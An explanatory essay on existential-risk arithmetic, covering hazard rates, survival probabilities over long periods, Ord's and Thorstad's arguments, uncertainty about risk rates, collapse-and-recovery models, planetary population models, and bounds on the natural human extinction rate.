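# Whether long-term survival requires reducing every existential risk to a negligible level

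## The claim and the arithmetic of long survival

Existential risk studies is an academic field that examines threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. A common argument in the field is that even if a civilisation faces only a small chance of destruction in any one century, a catastrophe will eventually happen if that chance never falls. To last, a civilisation must therefore bring every existential risk close to zero.

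Part of this argument is a mathematical fact, and the rest depends on how particular risks change over time. The rate at which large asteroids hit the Earth barely varies between millennia. Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as states keep them. A new technology may be dangerous at first and fairly harmless later, or the reverse. Whether humanity must reduce all of these risks to a negligible level is hard to discuss without exact terms and a little arithmetic.

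### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard definition of an existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom distinguished these risks from global disasters that humanity could endure, such as a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but people could eventually recover from either.

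The word "permanently" matters because a civilisation-wide catastrophe counts as existential only if it leads to a permanent endpoint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI disasters might unfold, lists three such endpoints: biological extinction, the loss of sufficient civilisational capacity, and the loss of meaningful human agency. The total existential risk is therefore the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it, plus the chance of reaching a permanent endpoint without such a catastrophe.

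Extinction is the standard example of what mathematicians call an absorbing state, a state that a process cannot leave. Survivors can rebuild institutions after a collapse, but extinction leaves no survivors, so it can only be prevented. A civilisation therefore has to survive each dangerous century in turn, because a single failure is permanent. Bostrom concluded that we cannot learn to manage this danger by trial and error, as we ordinarily do with others.

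The hazard rate is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given period, here a century, if none has happened before. The survival probability is the chance of getting through a stated period without one. Both are probabilities in Bostrom's sense, the best estimates people can make from what they know at the time. He counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people feared then that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. A hazard rate can therefore change because the world has changed or because people have learned more.

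Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, explains the distinction. A state risk comes from being in some condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody deflects it. A step risk comes from the transition between conditions, and a slower transition does not in general increase it. The entry classes natural risks as typically state risks and AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. It infers that most of the danger lies in transitions, since human activity accounts for most of the total risk. That doesn't strictly follow, because standing nuclear arsenals are man-made but pose a state risk.

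The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at roughly one in six and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. He warned readers not to treat the estimates as precise or completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

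Ord has since commented on these estimates but has not replaced them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, he said that none of them had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, but acknowledged that capable people in the field still think the danger is overblown. The calculations below therefore start from his rough estimate of one in six.

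### Multiplying the centuries

Write r₁ for the hazard rate of the first century, r₂ for that of the second, and so on. The survival probability over N centuries is the product

S(N) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_N).

Each factor is the chance that a civilisation that reaches the start of a century survives to its end. Because each chance is conditional on survival up to that point, their product is the exact chance of surviving all the centuries, even if the centuries are not independent.

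If the rate has the same value r in every century, the product becomes (1 − r) to the power N. At a constant one in six, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 5/6 to the tenth power, or about 16%. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about one in 83 million. Ord does not predict such low odds, because he expects the present danger to last a few centuries at most. His view is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The calculation shows what would follow if his estimate for this century were right but the risk never dropped.

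Lower constant rates give the following survival probabilities.

| Constant risk per century | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because a tenfold cut in a small constant risk extends survival only about tenfold. If the risk per century is r, the catastrophe arrives after 1/r centuries on average, and the chance of lasting that long is about 37% for any small r. At 0.1% a century, a civilisation has a 37% chance of reaching 100,000 years but only a 0.005% chance of reaching a million.

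An even chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, requires a constant existential risk of about 0.007% a century, or one in 14,000. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone is higher, at one in 10,000. If that estimate were correct and the risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years even if it removed every danger of its own making. The estimate is too rough to support such a precise figure, but it shows how demanding the target is.

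"Negligible" has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the length of time considered. A risk of 0.1% a century hardly matters over a thousand years, but over a million it makes catastrophe almost certain. From here on, a negligible risk is one with a hazard rate so low that the risk summed over the whole period in question stays small.

Unlike a state risk, a step risk enters the product only once. A transition with a one in ten chance of catastrophe multiplies the survival probability by 0.9, whether it takes ten years or a hundred. A civilisation could accept such a step and still last very long. Ten of them would leave it a 35% chance of survival. An endless series, one per century, would have the same effect as a constant state risk of 10% per century, so long-term survival depends on whether the steps eventually stop or become safer.

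The philosopher David Thorstad has used the product to criticise common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that, among other errors, these estimates focus on cumulative risk, the risk over the whole future, when the relevant quantity is the risk in one period. He also argues that they neglect background risk, the risk from everything other than the threat being reduced. For example, suppose that the risk is one in six in each of ten centuries and that an extraordinary effort removes all of it from the first. The chance of surviving the thousand years rises from 16% to 19%. If the later centuries were perfectly safe, the same effort would raise it from 83% to 100%. Thorstad concludes that the value of reducing existential risk is well below leading estimates. Someone who accepts his arithmetic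 can also conclude, as Ord does, that the later centuries need attention.

### Survival without end

If the risk per century stays constant at any level above zero, there is no chance of surviving for ever, because the probability of having survived shrinks towards zero as the centuries accumulate. *Survival Strategies* (2008) makes this point for yearly risks and adds that a positive chance of lasting indefinitely requires annual odds of survival that improve over time. The improvement must also be fast enough. Provided that no single century brings certain destruction, the chance of surviving for ever is positive if the sum of the risks in successive centuries, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite, and zero if the sum grows without limit.

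The proof uses the fact that 1 − r is never larger than e to the power −r, for any rate r. Multiplying over all centuries shows that the survival probability is at most e to the power of minus the summed rates. If the sum grows without limit, this bound falls to zero, and so does the survival probability. If the sum is finite, the rates from some century onwards add up to less than one. The chance of a catastrophe from then on cannot exceed the sum of those rates, so a civilisation that reaches that century has a positive chance of never suffering one. It also has a positive chance of getting there, because only finitely many centuries come before and none is certain to be fatal.

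If the hazard rate starts at one in six per century and halves every century (1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on), the rates add up to 1/3 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 70%. Most of the danger comes early, so a civilisation that gets through the first five centuries has a 99% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

*Survival Strategies* expresses total future risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of danger that would be as dangerous as the entire endless future. If each year's risk, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 60% of the previous year's, the total is two and a half years at risk. If the risk halves each period, the total is two periods. Two centuries with a one-in-six risk in each give a survival probability of 69%, close to the 70% above. The small difference comes from the logarithmic scale.

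In the other schedule, the hazard rate is one in six divided by the number of the century, which gives 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on. The first two values are the same as before, and the risk again tends to zero, but the sum of the rates grows without limit. That sum is one sixth of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, and enough further terms of the series always add at least another half. For example, 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed a half, as do the next four terms, and then the next eight. The chance of surviving forever is therefore zero.

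The survival probability approaches that zero extremely slowly. On this second schedule it is still about 60% after a thousand years, 19% after a million and 6% after a billion. A result about eternity can therefore be of very little use for judging survival over any period that people might care about. In the argument for negligible risk, the shift from one to the other tends to go unnoticed.

Ord calls the condition that a lasting civilisation needs existential security, a state in which existential risk is "low and kept low", as he put it in his 2024 talk. In *The Precipice* he illustrates it with a risk that starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century. The rates then add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is just over 90%. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord puts at about 5% of the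 time it has already survived. He likens the total risk, which must be finite, to a budget that generations must share over the whole future.

He also gave reasons to think such a decline need not require ever greater effort. Institutions built in one century continue to protect people in later centuries, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. The formula supports neither of these empirical claims. If safeguards decayed in some century, the rate would rise again.

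### Four claims that are easy to merge

The claim that long survival requires negligible risk may mean that each risk must be negligible, that the total risk must be negligible, that the total must keep falling, or that it must reach zero. These versions differ in strength, and some are false.

Long-term survival does not require zero risk. Under the halving schedule, risk never reaches zero, yet the chance of surviving forever is still 70%. Only a risk that stays constant through an endless future would have to be zero. Ord says in *The Precipice* that existential security does not require zero risk, which he considers an impossible target that might do harm to pursue. Some summaries of his view are less careful. The EA Forum's *Existential security* defines the term as "a stable state of negligible existential risk", which is compatible with some remaining danger, but it also describes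 the goal as making eventual failure impossible. That standard is far more demanding, and a reader who finds it absurd may reject the whole argument because of it.

Total risk per century must keep falling only if the future has no end. Even then it may rise now and then, though it must tend to zero. Over a finite period, a constant risk is enough if it is low enough. For example, a risk of one in a million per century gives a 99% chance of lasting a million years. A falling risk can also give a worse result than a constant one. Over a million years, a constant risk of 0.01% per century leaves a 37% chance of survival, while a risk of one in six divided by the number of the century (one in six in the first, one in twelve in the second, and so on) leaves 19%. Over a billion years the falling risk does better, because the constant one leaves practically no chance of survival.

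The arithmetic supports the claim about the total. A civilisation has a good chance of surviving a given period only if the hazard rates over that period add up to a small number. This holds for a thousand years or an endless future, whether the rates rise, fall or stay level. It does not determine how the risk is distributed over time, so nearly all of it could fall in one very dangerous century, with very little afterwards.

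It follows that each risk must be negligible as well, since no single risk can exceed the total. But a total made up of negligible risks may not itself be negligible. If there were 100 independent risks, each with a hazard rate of 0.01% a century, any one alone would leave a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Together they would add up to about 1% a century, so the average time to catastrophe would be around 10,000 years and the chance of surviving a million would be practically zero. For even odds of surviving a million years, each of the hundred would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million per century.

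*Universal Doomsday* (2013) gives a starker version of the same multiplication for N independent threats. It assumes no knowledge of the threats, so for each one it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the fraction of civilisations that survive. The average chance of surviving one threat is then one half, and the chance of surviving all of them is one half to the power N, or about one in a thousand for ten threats. Because the one half comes from an assumption of ignorance, the result is not a forecast. But threats that each look tolerable can still be fatal in combination, and threats that nobody has identified add to the danger.

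The total risk depends on whether the hundred risks are independent. It could be as low as 0.01% if they all struck in the same circumstances, because a civilisation can perish only once, and it would be exactly 1% if no two could strike together. The sum of the separate risks is therefore the most the total can be, and when the risks are small and independent, the total is only slightly lower.

One form of the claim about separate risks holds in full for an endless future. *Survival Strategies* illustrates it with a file copied onto hard drives that fail independently, with one new drive added every year. As the copies multiply, the chance that all of them fail in the same year shrinks fast enough to leave a positive chance that the data last forever. The scheme fails if there is a common-cause risk, an event with a constant yearly probability that can destroy every drive at once. *Survival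 Strategies* concludes that a lasting programme must eliminate all constant probabilities of universal destruction and leave only those that continue to decline. The same reasoning lies behind proposals to spread humanity over many settlements. A constant common-cause risk, however small, sets a minimum for the total yearly risk that progress against other dangers cannot lower.

### When nobody knows the rate

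All of these calculations take the hazard rates as known, but nobody knows them. Replacing an uncertain rate with its average gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose that somebody gives even odds to two constant hazard rates, one in six per century and 0.01% per century. The overall chance of lasting a million years is the average of the survival probabilities under the two rates. That probability is practically zero at the higher rate and about 37% at the lower one, so the overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the hazard rates instead gives about 8.3% per century, which would wrongly imply that a civilisation had almost no chance of lasting that long.

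Almost all of that 18% comes from the case in which the risk was very low from the start. Uncertainty therefore raises the forecast without creating an exception to the claim. If the rate is in fact one in six, humanity dies out early, whatever odds people gave beforehand. A forecast of long survival depends mostly on how likely it is that the hazard rate is tiny or will become so. If the probability of the safe case is one in ten instead of one in two, the forecast for a million years drops to about 4%.

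Surviving ten centuries gives a civilisation reason to raise its probability of being in the safe case from 50% to 86%. Its expected risk for the next century falls from 8.3% to 2.3%, and after fifty centuries it is down to about 0.012%. This happens even if nobody makes anything safer, since the underlying rate is constant in each case.

Sozou (1998) applied the same effect to how people value future rewards in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*. A reward that may never arrive is worth less than one in hand. If the risk of losing it has a known constant rate, its value should decline exponentially with delay, just as survival probability does. If the rate is uncertain, the effective discount rate falls as the delay grows, because a reward is likely to survive a long delay only if the hazard is low.

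A dispute between two economists illustrates the effect. Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in his work on climate policy, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was too high by a factor of at least ten. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, notes that someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should settle on a figure much closer to Ng's. The longer the period, the closer that figure is to Ng's. If Ng's estimate is taken as 0.01% a year, even odds between the two give the same probability of surviving a thousand years as a constant risk of 0.045% a year, which is not far from the midpoint. Over 100,000 years, the equivalent constant risk is 0.011% a year, barely above Ng's estimate.

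The essay also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving a full billion years. An even chance of surviving that long requires a constant hazard rate of about one in 14 million per century, and neither case in the example above comes close to that. Giving a moderate probability to surviving a billion years therefore amounts to giving a moderate probability to risk falling to something like that level and staying there.

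Uncertainty about the hazard rate cannot by itself produce a chance of surviving for ever. If every constant hazard rate per century between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely, the chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1), which is about 1% for 10,000 years and 0.01% for a million. The expected risk in each successive century, given survival until then, is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Like the earlier example, these risks decline slightly too slowly to have a finite sum, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. That chance is positive only if one gives some probability to a future in which the hazard rates have a finite sum.

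## Models of civilisation: steady state, growth, collapse and recovery

The calculations so far used a given hazard rate without modelling civilisation itself. A constant rate is most plausible if civilisation stays much the same. If people in 10,000 years had technology and conflicts similar to ours, they would probably face similar dangers. But if civilisation is changing fast, today's rate is a poor guide to the distant future.

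### What an equilibrium would have to be

A dynamic equilibrium is a condition that stays roughly constant because opposing processes balance each other and correct disturbances. The human body, for example, produces and loses heat, and keeps its temperature near 37°C by sweating or shivering. This works only within limits. Someone who falls into icy water loses heat faster than shivering can replace it, and will die without help.

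Anyone who calls civilisation a dynamic equilibrium therefore has to name the quantity that stays constant, the processes that balance, the mechanism that corrects disturbances, and the largest disturbance it can correct. The first three are clear in Daisyworld, a simulated planet. *How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term...*, an EA Forum summary of work by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, uses it to illustrate how life can keep a planet habitable. Black daisies absorb the star's heat and white ones reflect it. When the star's output changes, the mix shifts, which keeps the temperature in a range where daisies can grow.

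Civilisation has no obvious quantity that stays steady. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) says that world population grew from about 5 million people 10,000 years ago to 200 million in the year 1, one billion in 1835 and over 6.6 billion at the time of writing. World output grew by about 3,700% in the twentieth century. Technical knowledge has mostly accumulated from one generation to the next, although some regions have stagnated or lost ground for long periods. Parts of civilisation may still be in balance, as strategists say of nuclear deterrence, but that doesn't keep the whole steady.

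### Four kinds of future

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse and recovery of civilisation, a technological plateau near or somewhat above today's level, and what he calls a posthuman condition. In the last, technological or economic development would radically change human life, for instance by making lifespans vastly longer. Only recurrent collapse and the plateau would keep the human condition within roughly its present range, and he doubts that either would last.

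In the simplest plateau, civilisation stays at today's level. Bostrom finds this implausible because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100.

Growth at such rates cannot last very long either. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, less time than has passed since farming began, it would be more than 10^70 times its original size. The Milky Way contains very roughly 10^68 atoms, so each atom would have to support hundreds of economies as large as today's. People can get more value from the same materials, but it is hard to see how they could get that much more.

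*Searching for Technosignatures* (2019), which discusses how astronomers might detect other civilisations, notes that rising energy use eventually warms a planet directly. It predicts that any growing civilisation on a finite planet will meet limits while the threats to it compound over time.

The present looks like a transition, because output cannot keep growing as it has and an end to growth would be a large change. But we cannot infer from this how the transition will end. Growth could slow gradually over centuries, and a civilisation that had stopped growing could be safer or more dangerous than ours.

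Baum and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), reached a similar conclusion with different categories. They distinguished futures in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, undergoes a technological transformation or expands into space. They found the status quo unlikely to persist into the distant future, especially given long-term astronomical processes. The Sun, for example, is slowly getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for people in about a billion years. The status quo must therefore end some day, but this does not rule out its lasting another million years.

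Bostrom argues against a somewhat higher plateau by elimination. He sees no physical law that would stop technology there. Difficulty alone would only delay further progress, as long as people can divide the work into feasible steps. Some technologies may be too complex to develop by trial and error, but a plateau would require this barrier to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Humanity might also decide to stop, but that decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years.

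Bostrom argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on how complete his list of alternatives is. Several weak constraints acting together could hold technology back for a long time, even if each would fail alone. His reasoning makes a permanent plateau look unlikely, but it is less persuasive against one lasting a few thousand years.

Recurrent collapse comes closest to a dynamic equilibrium, because growth and collapse would keep civilisation within a limited range of development. Bostrom argues that this pattern would need "a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". The cause of the collapses would have to strike every advanced civilisation, even the best-run, because one that escaped would break the pattern, but it could never kill everyone. As with indefinite survival, the mathematics depends on how the risk changes over time. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction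 or a lasting breakthrough, and that chance doesn't shrink fast enough, the pattern is certain to end eventually.

Bostrom thinks a plateau might last longer than a cycle because a society could deliberately keep itself from changing. A very stable political system might use surveillance and population control to preserve the existing order, which would be a case of lock-in. However, if this permanently curtailed humanity's potential, it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if the society remained stable.

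A civilisation can survive by passing through many conditions, even if none of them would be safe to remain in for ever, provided that it doesn't spend too long in the dangerous ones. A safe enough path through them could include the end of our present way of life.

### Populations and their planets

Some mathematical models allow a civilisation to settle into equilibrium. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models a population that changes its planet by consuming the planet's resources. The paper examines whether any technological civilisation would go through something like the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has altered the Earth as a whole.

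*Anthropocene-Generalized* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of a model that resembles the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. Resources let the population grow, but using them damages the planet, and the damage then holds the population back. In the simplest version, the civilisation has a single resource. In the next, it can also use a resource that does a different amount of damage, as when people replace coal with solar power. The most complex version adds runaway effects, in which damage to the planet causes further damage.

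All three versions produce the same three kinds of outcome. In some runs the population rises smoothly to a level that the planet can sustain. In others it overshoots, and part of it dies off before the rest stabilises. In the remaining runs it collapses towards zero. According to the University of Rochester's account of the work, some civilisations switch to a cleaner resource too late and collapse after seeming to level off for a while. According to the same account, it isn't clear whether a collapse in the model means that the species dies out completely.

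Frank told the writer of the EA Forum summary that the three outcomes are roughly equally likely in the model. This is not an estimate of humanity's chances, because the proportions depend on which planets and civilisations the group chose to simulate, and nobody knows how common each kind is in reality. The work does show that the same simple feedbacks can lead to a steady state or to ruin, depending on how fragile the planet is and how early its inhabitants respond.

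A later model makes the role of the assumptions easier to see. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, represented a civilisation that gets all its energy by burning fuel. Write N for its population, P for the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and T for the planet's average temperature, with P₀ and T₀ for the starting values. The equations for the population and the carbon dioxide are

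dN/dt = min[N·R₊, R₀(N_max − N)] − N·R₋

R₊ = R₀(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP)

R₋ = R₀((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

dP/dt = C·N.

R₀ is the population's growth rate before it industrialises, and N_max is the largest population the planet can support. R₊ is the growth that technology makes possible. The model uses carbon dioxide as its measure of technology, so R₊ rises with emissions and doubles once they have added ΔP to the carbon dioxide level. The "min" caps growth as the population nears N_max. R₋ is the loss caused by warming. It grows with the square of the temperature rise and cancels out R₀ when warming reaches ΔT, the civilisation's tolerance. C is each person's yearly contribution to the carbon dioxide level. A separate climate model calculates the temperature.

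One ratio largely determines what happens:

γ = D·C·N_max / (R₀·ΔT),

where D is the warming caused by each extra unit of carbon dioxide. The top line is the yearly warming that a full planet would cause. Dividing by ΔT gives the fraction of the tolerated warming used up each year, and dividing by R₀ converts this from years into the time the population naturally takes to grow. If γ is well below one, the population fills the planet before the climate changes much. If γ is well above one, warming stops growth long before that.

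For the Earth, Savitch and colleagues started the model in 1820 with a tolerance of 5 degrees and obtained γ = 1.94. The results for other planets depended heavily on how much carbon dioxide was in the air at the start. One planet, which could support 20 billion people, began with about as much as preindustrial Earth. Its population peaked at 10.5 billion and halved over the next two centuries. Another began with roughly twenty times as much, so further emissions made less difference, and its population reached 89% of capacity. With very little carbon dioxide at the start, the population peaked at about a thousandth of capacity. Savitch and colleagues conclude that climate change would cut growth short for most civilisations on planets suited to complex life.

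The model reproduces the rise in the Earth's population and temperature over the past two centuries, but the group had adjusted the death rate and emissions per person to fit that record. The fit therefore tests the model's description of growth, and there are no data on the decline it predicts afterwards. The model also gives no reason to think that a lasting equilibrium is impossible. Its last equation only adds carbon dioxide, so the temperature cannot settle as long as there are people burning fuel. The group left out the natural removal of carbon dioxide because it takes around a million years, and they left the civilisation's own response to later work.

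The outcome changes if nature or technology removes a fixed share k of the excess carbon dioxide each year, so that dP/dt = C·N − k(P − P₀). If we also assume, to keep the algebra simple, that warming is proportional to the added carbon dioxide and that technology doesn't raise growth, the equations have a stable equilibrium for any k above zero. If removal is just strong enough for warming to level off at 5 degrees with a population at capacity, the population settles at 68% of capacity with 3.4 degrees of warming. If removal is four times weaker, it settles at 25% with 5 degrees. When k is small, the population first overshoots and then drops well below its final level. In the equations, the population always recovers because it is treated as a smooth quantity that can shrink without reaching zero. A real population consists of individuals and would die out if it fell low enough.

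In this modified model, the population is the quantity that stays constant. Growth balances losses, emissions balance removal, and warming brings the population back down if it grows too large. The equilibrium can withstand only disturbances up to a certain size, which depends on factors the simple equations leave out, such as runaway warming and the minimum number of people needed for the population to survive.

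### Steady but mortal

These planetary models contain no wars, pandemics or other random events, so a civilisation that reaches the steady state stays there for ever. The EA Forum summary also notes that a civilisation that survives its effect on the environment could still destroy itself in a nuclear war.

Suppose a civilisation in dynamic equilibrium faces random shocks. It returns to the same condition after any shock below a certain size, but dies out after a larger one. If shocks of every size stay as frequent as before, its chance of dying out is the same in every century. This constant hazard rate makes long survival very unlikely, unless no shock can ever exceed what the civilisation can bear.

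Human mortality is a good comparison. Bostrom notes that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Their body would stay in equilibrium, healing from injuries and infections and never ageing, but an accident or fatal illness would still kill them eventually.

A simple model of collapse and recovery shows how a civilisation can look stable and still eventually die out. Suppose, using invented figures, that in each century an advanced society has a 5% chance of collapsing and a 1% chance of dying out, while a collapsed society has a 50% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of dying out. Otherwise, the society stays in its current state. Extinction is the only absorbing state, meaning the only one a society can never leave.

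If a million civilisations all start out advanced, then after one century 940,000 are still advanced, 50,000 have collapsed and 10,000 are extinct. The proportions among the survivors soon settle at about 91% advanced and 9% collapsed, where the number of societies that collapse balances the number that recover. After five centuries the mix is within a fifth of a percentage point of those values, and it stays there.

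However, the number of surviving civilisations keeps falling. Each has a 1% chance of dying out every century, whether or not it has collapsed, so its chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. By then, around 333,000 of the original million are advanced, 33,000 are collapsed and 634,000 are extinct. After a million years, almost certainly none would be left.

Historians in a surviving civilisation could learn little about its risk of extinction from its past, because civilisations that die out leave no historians. Over 10,000 years, they would find four or five collapses on average, nearly all followed by recovery. The record would look much the same without the 1% risk of extinction, so they could easily mistake the recoveries for evidence that their society was very resilient and that something always pulled it back from disaster.

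Changing the figures for collapsed societies gives a stranger result. The table keeps the advanced society's 1% chance of dying out throughout.

| Chance of collapse | Recovery of a collapsed society | Extinction of a collapsed society | Survivors that are advanced | Survival over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 37% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 91% | 37% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 92% | 18% |
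| 5% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 5% |

If a collapsed society's chance of dying out rises from 1% to 10% per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years halves. The share of surviving societies that are advanced rises slightly, from 91% to 92%, because more of the collapsed ones have died out. Judging safety by the condition of the survivors would therefore wrongly suggest an improvement.

The example assumes that people can rebuild after a global collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but that would make rebuilding an advanced civilisation permanently impossible. He also points out that every recorded collapse has been local, so other societies could carry on where the failed one left off. History is therefore evidence that recovery is likely when a society has neighbours to learn from and trade with, but much weaker evidence that it is likely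 after a global collapse.

### Whether societies learn from disasters

One objection to keeping the probabilities fixed is that people who live through a disaster usually try to prevent the next one, so the risk should fall over time. The usual reply is that extinction leaves no survivors to learn from it.

Both points are correct. If societies learned so much from their collapses that they never collapsed again, survival in the original example would not change. Advanced societies would still die out at 1% per century, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be 37%. If collapsed societies have a 10% chance of dying out, preventing collapse raises the chance of lasting 10,000 years from 18% to 37%, but no higher. The remaining risk comes from disasters that take a society straight from prosperity to extinction, and no society has experience of those to learn from.

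The objection is much stronger if the lessons of a survivable disaster also apply to a fatal one. Suppose people learn enough from each collapse to halve the risk of extinction from then on, starting from the original 1%. The risk then falls fast enough to give a civilisation about a 67% chance of never dying out.

How far such lessons carry over depends on the kind of danger. Doctors and governments learn a good deal from a pandemic that kills a few million people about one that might kill billions. But if a new technology would either work on the first attempt or destroy everyone, there would be no smaller accidents to study. Preparations also tend to lapse when people forget a danger that hasn't appeared for several generations.

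People can sometimes act on a forecast instead. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They relied on atmospheric science and early measurements of the damage rather than waiting for the harm a much thinner ozone layer would have caused. The late switch to clean resources in Frank's model shows that foresight must lead to a response before the damage passes the point of no return, which may be well before the damage becomes obvious.

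### Slow failures and combined ones

Another objection is that researchers often consider existential risks one by one, such as asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and ask whether each could kill everyone. This approach can miss cases where a civilisation fails gradually or where several moderate problems together destroy it.

The third row of the table contains such a case, with a total extinction risk that settles at about 1.7% per century. Almost half of that risk comes from societies that had already collapsed when something else wiped them out. A researcher who asked only what could wipe out a flourishing society would find the 1% risk that applies to advanced societies, but would leave out collapse because it doesn't kill everyone.

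In the last row, only the chance of recovery changes. It falls from 50% to 10% per century, perhaps because people have used up the easily reached fuels or lost essential skills. The chance of lasting 10,000 years drops from 18% to 5%, and about three quarters of the risk of extinction now comes through collapse.

Bostrom summarises two well-known explanations of why past societies collapsed, which give some idea of how a slow failure might develop. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, such as by adding officials, roads and armies. Each addition eventually brings less benefit than the one before, and societies that cannot scale back may collapse under the burden. The geographer Jared Diamond stressed environmental causes such as deforestation, soil damage and overhunting. He also described "creeping normalcy", in which people accept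 a series of small losses that they would have resisted if they had come all at once.

Attempts to reduce risk can also increase it. Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that extra safety mechanisms make complex systems harder to understand and give their parts new ways to interact badly. A site that hires more guards, for example, also has more insiders whom an attacker might recruit. Safeguards can still be worthwhile, but their effects on separate risks cannot simply be added together.

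This objection has limits. Many slow failures are reversible, and slowness gives people time to notice and respond. The collapses that Tainter and Diamond studied ended particular societies but left the species intact. Climate change may hold back a population without ending it, as in some runs of Frank's model. A slow failure is existential only if people can never recover from it, or if it leaves them unable to survive something else.

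The objection does undermine the idea that a civilisation can show it is safe by finding each risk on a list negligible. The total risk that matters for long-term survival includes the chance that one problem makes another fatal. This total depends on how quickly people could recover from a global collapse, which nobody has been able to measure.

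## Asteroids and other natural hazards

Natural hazards have the longest record of all existential risks. Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars threatened our ancestors much as they threaten us, and for nearly all of that time nobody could do anything about them. A constant hazard rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for natural risks, although it is hard to justify for the total risk to a civilisation that keeps changing. The assumption also fits the fossil record, in which the risk of extinction for many groups of animals stays roughly constant over time.

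### The evidence from survival so far

Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* directly, because the species has not gone extinct. Adding up the known hazards would miss the unknown ones. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead calculated how likely our survival so far would be at different extinction rates, a method that covers every natural hazard, known or unknown.

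If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the probability that a species survives for t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the formula to calculate the likelihood of μ, which is the probability that humans would have survived this long if μ were the true rate. That probability is 10% at an annual risk of one in 87,000, and about one in a million at one in 14,000. They concluded that the annual risk is probably below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000.

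The bounds from the same calculation are lower for longer records. The last column of the table shows the chance of surviving another million years if the true rate were as high as the 10% bound.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk at 10% likelihood | Yearly risk at one-in-a-million likelihood | Survival over a million years at the 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.001% |
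| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 2% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 32% |

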